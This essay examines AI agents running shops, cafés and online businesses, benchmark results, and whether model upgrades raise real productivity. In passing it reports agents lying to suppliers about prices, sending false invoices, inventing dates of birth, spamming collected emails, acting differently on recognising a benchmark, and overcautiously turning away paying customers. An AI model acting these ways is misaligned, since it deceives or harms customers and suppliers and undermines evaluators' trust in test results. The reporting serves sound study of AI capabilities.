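In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million by inventing a product, planning how to sell it online, finding manufacturers and listing it for sale (Fortune, 2023). He wanted to find out whether a machine "is capable of making a meaningful impact in the world" (Information Age, *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money*). He expected AI to create and sell products autonomously within two years (The Decoder, *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*). In January 2026, he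 restated the test and specified that the AI must make the money legally (Agarwal, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, 2026).

Suleyman's test requires a tenfold return, which is far more than an agent needs to fund itself. An agent that reliably turned $100,000 into $110,000 in a year, after all its costs, would fail the test but could pay for its own expansion. An agent could also pass by luck. If it staked the whole $100,000 on a fair bet that paid tenfold, it would pass one time in ten, so someone who ran ten copies, each making its own bet, could expect about one to pass. The average return across all the copies therefore matters much more than the best copy's return.

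### Project Vend

The best-known experiment began with a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them manage businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shopkeeper, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

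By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with total sales of more than $14,000. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while Andon's staff restocked the machines and helped with orders for a fee. Andon concluded in its *Safety Report* (2025) that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff had regularly intervened.

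One of its examples shows how much those interventions could matter. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and it sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. After someone asked whether it could afford this, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon for advice and cancelled the orders. If a shop received such help, its accounts would overstate what its agent could do alone.

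In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. It also gave Claudius better tools, including stock records that always showed what each item had cost. The shop grew to several machines in three cities, and weeks with a loss became rare. Because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, it is unclear how much the better model contributed. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A firm could have introduced that rule without a new model.

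Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Shared blind spots are also why voting among copies of a model adds so little.

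People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved each purchase. They also corrected the agents' mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An independent shop would have had to pay for this labour and advice, or accept the consequences of going without them.

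The shop's results also depended on its customers. Anthropic says the shop did better partly because employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tried new tactics when Anthropic gave them the system. Futurism reports that their agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. It went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

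### Profits in a simulated year

Simulations avoid most of these complications and are easy to repeat. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the original version of Andon's benchmark, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit. But every model had some runs that collapsed, for example after it misread a delivery schedule, and the models rarely recovered. The collapses did not seem to depend on when the model's working memory filled up. They look more like the uncorrected mistakes that spread through long jobs.

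Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 to run a simulated vending machine for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, and customers demand refunds. The score is the average bank balance at the end.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, or about four times what the best model made. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives the same estimate.

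All these models easily met the self-funding condition inside the simulation. Running GPT-6 Sol for a year cost $104 in computing, compared with $810 for Astra. After subtracting that cost and the initial $500, Sol made about $13,800 and Astra about $14,200. If someone supplied the machines, one year of Sol's profit could pay for more than 130 further years of running Sol. Copies of Sol, though it is slightly weaker, would therefore be a better investment than copies of Astra as long as there were good places to put them.

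Andon Labs also finds that the best score has risen by about $822 a month, in nearly a straight line. That steady rise favours the multiplier explanation, although scores within a single family of models can change much faster. Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35 of its $500, while Grok 4.5 ended with $3,887 and Grok 4.6 with $9,047.

However, a benchmark that models can recognise may measure how they behave in tests. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, the model recalled details of the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's closure as a trap. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Such caution might be sensible in a test full of tricks, but it would lose a real shop money.

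The simulation also leaves out one of the hardest parts of business, which is getting customers to notice you. The agent already has a machine on a street in San Francisco, and simulated customers buy from it according to the price, the season and the weather.

### Real businesses in 2026

In 2026 Andon moved on to radio stations, a shop and a café. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April with an AI manager called Luna. Luna had a budget of $100,000, according to Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026). In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the staff policy it had written, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). According to Slashdot's summary, an SFGate journalist visited the following month and found the shop without customers and losing money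 fast.

An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, managed the Stockholm café with a budget of about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees, and sometimes ordered bread so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In about a month the café took $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of its budget. Some of that money went on setup, so a longer period would be a fairer test. Three days after Landymore's article, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented the same café as a success.

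Online businesses don't need staff to serve customers in person, so they come closer to testing the agent alone. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and its own computer. It improved the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447, of which $99.50 was the agent's cash and most of the rest was presumably computing costs.

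Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment with seven models for 72 hours, giving each $300 and telling it to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing and spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them advertising. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of the time, one of them for over 40 hours without a break, and the ability to work around the clock is little use to an agent that has nothing useful to do.

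Andon Labs' latest experiment, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had the best models available (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each come up with and start five businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, a browser and email, and the agent could start other agents to help. It had to deliver within 24 hours and could not send unsolicited messages. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

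| Model | Sales from five businesses | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. Astra interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers and sold nothing, but it ranked first because it spent the least. Its lead over Fable could easily be chance. Their average losses differed by $114, while Fable's five losses ranged from $95 to $503, and there were few businesses to compare.

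Fable was closer to breaking even than the table suggests. It sold permit reports to builders and funeral programmes to families, among other things, and all its customers came through Google advertisements. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on the advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, with the same clicks and prices, its revenue would have been about $1,640, and its total loss would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70, excluding the cost of filling the extra orders. The typical business has also had more time to improve its website than Fable, which had three days.

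But Andon's figures exclude the cost of computing. Bottleneck's agents each used about $400 of computing in a similar period. If Andon's agents used as much, the average loss across all 15 businesses was about $580, not $183. This estimate is rough because the models and tools differed, but computing may well have cost more than everything the agents bought.

### Freelance work without the business

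Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers had done for pay, but it does not test selling. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

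Somebody else has already found the client, agreed the price and decided what the client needs. The index therefore measures whether a model can produce work worth paying for. This makes it a better measure of competence than profit, which also depends on advertising, competition and access to a bank account. Fable can often do a professional's job but is much worse at finding clients, which may be why it could do well on the index and still lose money in all five of its businesses.

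Whether an agent with a score of 41.3% makes money also depends on how much its failures cost. Suppose it took on 100 projects at $200 each, spent $10 on computing per project, and clients paid for 41. After paying for computing, it would have $7,200 to cover the 59 failures, so it would make a profit if they cost an average of less than $122 each in refunds, complaints and lost business. An agent with the same score that could recognise its own bad work and decline those jobs would do much better.

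### What else affects profit

An AI-run business can owe its profit to its human staff. The café's baristas made the food and changed the menu when the bread didn't come. The company behind an agent also lends it a legal identity, as Andon did when it signed the café's lease. Novelty can bring in customers an ordinary shop wouldn't attract. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, argues that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to publicise Andon, and admits that articles about the shop add to the publicity. Andon might gain from such publicity even if the shop never made a profit.

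Cheating can also raise profits, so Suleyman was right to add the word "legally". In the simulation, Andon Labs caught Opus 5.5 telling a new supplier that its old supplier's prices were about 21% lower than what it had really paid. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had made up. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, so a good score doesn't require dishonesty. In Bottleneck's real-money test, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had not done. Bottleneck cancelled them at once, but if even a few of the strangers had paid, Qwen would have beaten every honest agent in the test.

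AI agents' lack of a recognised legal status also holds profits down. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help that the rules did not allow. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a form, while Neon twice made one up. A person with the same business skills would have filled in these forms in a minute. These failures support the too-early explanation, since society could give agents legal status. But they explain little of Fable's loss, because Fable had a working bank account and real customers.

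Competition can remove the profit of even a very competent agent. Andon also ran GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 against one another, with their machines at the same location. Each ended with 12% to 27% less than it had made alone. In a real market, more rivals could keep entering until most of the benefit went to customers.

The money an AI system earns without human help also differs from the money people earn by using AI. A designer who earns an extra $1,000 a month with Claude's help still chooses the clients, notices bad drafts and deals with clients when work is late. AI companies' own revenue comes largely from such users. Both sums could be enormous even if no AI agent could keep a business running by itself.

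### A cleaner test

A better experiment would give each business enough money to run for a year. Andon's 15 businesses lost an average of $57 a day, so $1,000 would have lasted less than three weeks, and a year would have required about $21,000. A year would give an agent time to recover its setup costs and learn from customers, and the result would depend less on demand in the weeks before Christmas. Computing, refunds, fees and human labour should all come out of the same account.

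If results vary as much as Fable's, researchers would need about 45 businesses per model to estimate the average profit to within $50. Results would probably vary more over a year, so they would then need more businesses. They should publish every run, including those that go bankrupt in the first week.

They should also record everything that people do for the agent, how long it takes and what hiring someone to do it would cost. One small business already does part of this. In Running Unattended's *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026), an AI called Tally, which had $100 to spend, reports no revenue after two weeks and links to a list of every request it made to its human owner. Two of its ideas needed the owner to open an account, which never happened. In a cleaner test, a clerk would open such accounts, sign forms and move boxes whenever the agent asked, but would never offer advice. If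 the agent then failed, it would be only because it lacked judgement, customers or money.

A human comparison group is essential, because most people would also struggle to make a profit from a new business in 77 hours. People with the same capital and clerk would run as many businesses as each model does, some using AI and some not. All the shops could carry the same notice that an AI may be in charge, so that customers' curiosity would affect them all equally.

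The researchers could then vary one condition at a time.

| Change | Threshold explanation | Multiplier explanation | Too-early explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a better model | Several models earn almost nothing, then one earns a great deal | Takings rise steadily with competence | Little change |
| Run more copies | Weak models still earn almost nothing, strong ones expand quickly | Total takings grow for weak and strong models until customers run short | Gains only where people already accept AI-run firms |
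| Supply accounts, permissions and a first group of customers | Weak models still fail | Takings rise somewhat | Today's models become clearly profitable |
| Keep the same model for several years | Losses continue | Takings level off | Takings keep growing as customers and suppliers adapt |

An AI system's revenue is more informative than its first profit. If revenue per copy rises steadily from $90 to $110 while each copy costs $100, the number of copies goes from shrinking to growing, which is consistent with the multiplier explanation. The threshold explanation would gain much more support if revenue stayed near zero through several releases and then rose far above costs with the next one. Researchers would also need to rerun the old models whenever computing became cheaper.

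## Does real-world impact jump when a better model arrives?

If the threshold explanation is right, most new models will have little effect on a company that changes nothing else, but one will have a large effect. AI improves all the time, so researchers first have to decide how large a change counts as a jump.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts (2019), a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a *discontinuity* in years of earlier progress. Its researchers extend the past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, find when it would have reached the new record, and count how many years early the record came. Suppose the best score on a test has risen by two points a month. A model that scores 14 points above the trend is seven months early. If scores had risen by only one point a month, a model 14 points above the trend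 would be 14 months early.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported AI Impacts' results for 37 trends, including the height of buildings and the power of explosives. Ten events brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five clear cases brought between ten and a hundred years. About 32% of the trends contained a century-sized jump, but that is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends with jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about 4 in 50 technologies, or perhaps fewer, would show one.

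The size of a jump can depend heavily on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that allows for this it was only 11 to 13 years ahead. It was also a commercial failure, never filling its holds and running at a loss until its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables.

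Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of ships, compared with 0.7 in other measures. Benchmark scores are also features of products. A new AI model may bring a jump in scores without one in use, or a jump in use without one in what people achieve.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, closely matches the threshold explanation, with speed corresponding to the digital advantages and range to competence. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but their speed was useless for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

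### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described many tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. On three-digit addition, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Wei and colleagues called such abilities *emergent* because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

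Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and gets each digit right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, that rises to 33%, and at 95%, to 77%. Steady progress on digits then looks like a sudden ability to add. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's progress became smooth. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

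Later work found that some turning points remain when the scoring changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that extra training on a task moved its turning point to weaker models, which helped the researchers predict when models without that training would reach it. A turning point can therefore be real and still depend on how much training a model gets on the task.

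Schaeffer's reply matters less where customers also give no partial credit. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person. A payments firm would be right to ignore a model that gets 80% of digits correct and adopt a much better one later, and a benchmark's scoring rule would not explain that sudden adoption. Partial credit is reasonable for a draft letter, because someone can correct the weak sentences.

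The reply is still useful for forecasting. Someone who tracked success on single digits could tell roughly when the payments firm would change its mind. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missiles, which cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted that a jump would come once rockets had enough range.

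### Coding agents and Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. Within three months the software engineer Steve Newman, who had given up programming in early 2023, was building an ambitious set of personal tools without looking at the code. In *45 Thoughts About Agents* he wrote that this had probably not been possible before Opus 4.5, and called it a threshold effect. Willison (2026) also felt that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were small improvements that had tipped "across an invisible capability line".

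Test scores showed no comparable jump. On a standard set of software bugs, Opus 4.5 beat the earlier Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. METR estimated Opus 4.5's task horizon at 1.5 times that of GPT-5, which was released three and a half months earlier; the trend would have predicted about 1.8 times.

Use of coding agents rose much more sharply. *Agentic Much?* (2026) tracked when 26,883 GitHub projects first showed signs of using them. Adoption slowed between September and December 2025, then picked up sharply at the start of 2026. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted about 850,000 commits (saved changes to code) by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, from March to November 2025 and about 886,000 from December to April, nearly twice as many per month.

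However, on the day of the release, Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds, raised usage limits, and gave Claude Code a better planning mode and a desktop version. At a medium setting, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score while writing 76% less text. Its text cost more per word, but the same score still cost about 60% less, not counting the text the model had to read. Many developers may therefore have started using a model this good because they could now afford it.

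Newman himself says that AI's impact is the product of eight factors, including the software around the model, users' skill and the reorganisation of work, and that all eight were advancing. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". A *harness* is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages long conversations.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the test. The model mattered far more. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of these tasks, depending on the run and the harness, and the weakest model solved 10 to 15. These results make it less likely that the harness alone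 caused the change in November, but the tests didn't cover how a harness helps a person plan work or supervise several agents.

*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) describes how Willison spent the weekend before the release using a preview of Opus 4.5 on a large revision of one of his programs. The preview expired on Sunday evening with work left to do, so he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He concluded that this kind of coding was a poor way to tell the models apart. If a threshold existed, it lay in harder work than this.

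Publicity probably contributed too. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026 for *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). An engineer's odds of trying GitHub's command-line agent were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it as when none did.

### Did developers get more done?

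Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program) than they would have otherwise. The gain is substantial, but these engineers got new tools as well as newer models.

METR has run the best-known experiments on this question. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

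METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. For the original ten, AI now cut the time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Going from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster could make it sensible for people who had sensibly refused to use AI to start using it. But the same change could happen without a sudden jump, if AI-assisted work steadily became 31% faster relative to unaided work. The intervals from the two trials also overlap, so it isn't certain that anything changed. The second trial began months before Opus 4.5 came out, so it can't isolate the effect of that model.

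METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten 10-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The true saving is 27.5%, but if the developer withholds those three, the measured saving will be only 5%.

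METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some developers off. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions that tended to raise the estimate. The first trial may also have been missing tasks, though to a lesser extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

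Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

### When the government took a model away

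In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, starting three days after its release. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the suspension to study the effect of changing only the model. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. During the suspension, most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

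Losing Fable 5 made little difference. The share of pull requests that developers merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with the model (95% interval from 1.4 lower to 4.3 higher). The Fable users opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. Hua also studied five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 and again found no significant rise in the share merged.

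This measure had little room to improve. Before the upgrades, developers merged about 94.5% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample from the suspension study, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge shows that the developer was satisfied. A one-line correction also counts the same as a major new feature. But the share merged within an hour didn't rise after upgrades, although it was only about three quarters and had room to. The number merged per week rose by an insignificant 2.4%.

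Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. After an upgrade, pull request descriptions didn't get longer and the share of pull requests that added features didn't rise, so developers did not seem to be using the better model for harder jobs. This supports the too-early explanation, since a better model can't help much until people change what they ask of it. It also fits the threshold explanation if coding agents had passed the threshold before the upgrades Hua studied, which began in February 2026 and so don't include Opus 4.5.

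The results count against a simple multiplier, in which every gain in competence brings a similar gain in output, but they don't rule out a weaker one. The interval for weekly merged pull requests ran from a fall of 4.9% to a rise of 10.2%. If each upgrade added 10%, five upgrades would add about 61%, yet a study of this size could easily miss each 10% gain.

Use of Fable 5 varied much more than output did. The developers used it for 82% of their pull requests in its first three days, but 27% after it came back. Price or usage limits may explain some of the fall, but people also like to try new things. A jump in use in the week of a release is therefore weak evidence of lasting value.

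### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their software, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. AI Impacts wouldn't count a lead of under ten years as a discontinuity, but seven months is a long time in a field where companies replace their best models several times a year.

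*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a step up, though in a field already improving rapidly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger TheZvi attributes much of the gain to the model's larger size. On this view, Mythos fit the existing trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but it still crossed a threshold beyond which AI hacking became frightening.

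The tests mostly measured how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a different skill, and the evidence for a jump in it is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were searching much harder. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program that several AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

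These two skills may fit different explanations. Many copies of a weaker model can search different parts of a program for flaws, and each copy adds something, as the multiplier explanation predicts. Building an attack takes a series of steps that must all work, so an attacker may gain nothing from a model until it can complete them all. Testing an attack is also conclusive, since it either works or doesn't. Epoch AI thinks the ability to build attacks helps defenders too, because a model that can show a flaw is exploitable raises fewer false alarms, so people spend less time checking its reports.

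### Ciphers and mathematics

People used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI users had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

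This was a jump in results as well as in test scores, but a list of unsolved ciphers exaggerates jumps because it contains only ciphers that earlier methods failed to solve or that nobody had seriously tried. One better method can therefore solve many of them at once. Early successes also encourage more people to try. Giving the same ciphers to a model from early 2026 could separate these causes. If it solved most of them, the ability existed before people used it, as the too-early explanation predicts.

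Solutions to ciphers are easy to check reliably, because a wrong key normally produces nonsense. For a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another, about 30 letters of English are usually enough to leave only one sensible reading.

AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 was even more remarkable, and included a proof in November of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), recalls predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September. But the size of his error doesn't show that progress jumped. Models solved under 2% of the problems when the test appeared in late 2024, so a steady gain of about four points a month would have taken them to 94%.

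A famous open problem stays open until someone has a complete proof, so models that get steadily better at long arguments may produce no major theorems for years and then several within months. Mathematicians can also check a proof much more easily than they can find one, and software can check proofs written in a formal language. Once the first famous problems were solved, companies had good reason to spend more on the rest, so greater effort probably explains part of the run of solutions.

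The clearest jumps in results thus came in ciphers and mathematics, which have strong verifiers. Scores have also jumped in other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

### Patterns across many releases

Only a series of releases could settle the question. Suppose a team keeps the same staff and tools while using four successive models for six months each, with each model scoring higher on tests than the last by the same amount. The table gives invented figures for the number of projects the team finishes per month.

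| | First month with each model | Sixth month with each model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold explanation | 10, 10, 10, 30 | 10, 10, 10, 30 |
| Multiplier explanation | 10, 12, 14, 17 | 10, 12, 14, 17 |
| Too-early explanation | 10, 14, 19, 27 | 14, 19, 27, 38 |

In the last row, output grows while the team uses each model but stays the same when a new one arrives. Someone who compared only the first month with each model would see 10, 14, 19 and 27 and credit the new models with gains that came from the team's learning.

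Real teams do many kinds of work, and an average across them could hide a threshold in each. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, suggests in *Gradually, then Suddenly* that organisations keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do, and retry them with each new model. Willison gives similar advice, and asks AI companies to publish examples of tasks that their previous model failed and their new one completes.

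Such a list would avoid the problem in Hua's study, where developers were already merging nearly everything. For a fair test, the list should include ordinary paid work as well as puzzles, and the tasks and the standard for success should be fixed before the release. The old model should also get the new tools, and as many attempts as its successor could make for the same money. If each release solved a few more tasks, that would favour the multiplier explanation, or thresholds spread widely across different jobs. If one model solved most of them while its predecessor still failed, that would be strong evidence for a general threshold. If the old model could now do most of them too, that would mean the tools or the users had improved, and had been part of the reason for the earlier failures.

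## Does a model's impact keep growing after its release?

If the too-early explanation is right, an unchanged model should do more for its users in its third year than in its first. The best-known precedent is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David used to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s.

### Why gains can take decades

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was in use. The factory owners in Narayanan's example only swapped the engine for an electric motor and mostly kept the shafts. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter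 single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

Power stations were selling electricity by the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links electrification to a surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Electricity also became cheaper and motors better over the same decades, so this history doesn't cleanly test whether a technology's impact grows with time alone.

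Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course through their four stages: new methods, products, adoption, and changes in how people work. Freezing a model stops only the first stage. Developers can still build better products around it, more firms can start using those products, and firms that already use them can reorganise.

Reorganising costs money before it raises output, and this distorts productivity statistics. Suppose 100 people make $100,000 of goods a week, and then ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. The other 90 make $90,000 a week, so output per hour appears to fall by 10%, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output, even though it may be valuable. The next year the ten return to production, and all 100 people make $120,000 a week. Output per hour now appears to have risen by a third, although it is only 20% higher than before the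 redesign.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the shape it makes on a chart. They estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure when such hidden investments in computers and software are counted. In an earlier version, they put the gap at 11.3% for 2004, so official figures understated growth between 2004 and 2017 by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. They also judged the effects of AI "small but growing", but that was in 2018, before ChatGPT.

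A dip in output is not evidence that a gain will follow, because output falls just as much when a firm puts ten people on a useless AI project as when it puts them on a valuable redesign.

### Following one frozen model

The ideal test would keep one model unchanged and at a constant price for several years while following the same users. If each user kept getting more value from the model and using it for a wider range of tasks, something other than the model must have been limiting them. If both trends levelled off within a few months, the too-early explanation would be doubtful, at least for the kind of work those users did.

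Following the same users over time is important because averages can mislead when new users join. Suppose 1,000 early users each get $100 of value a month from a model. A year later, they each get $130 a month, but 2,000 less enthusiastic users have joined and get $50 each. The average has fallen from $100 to about $77, although every early user has gained.

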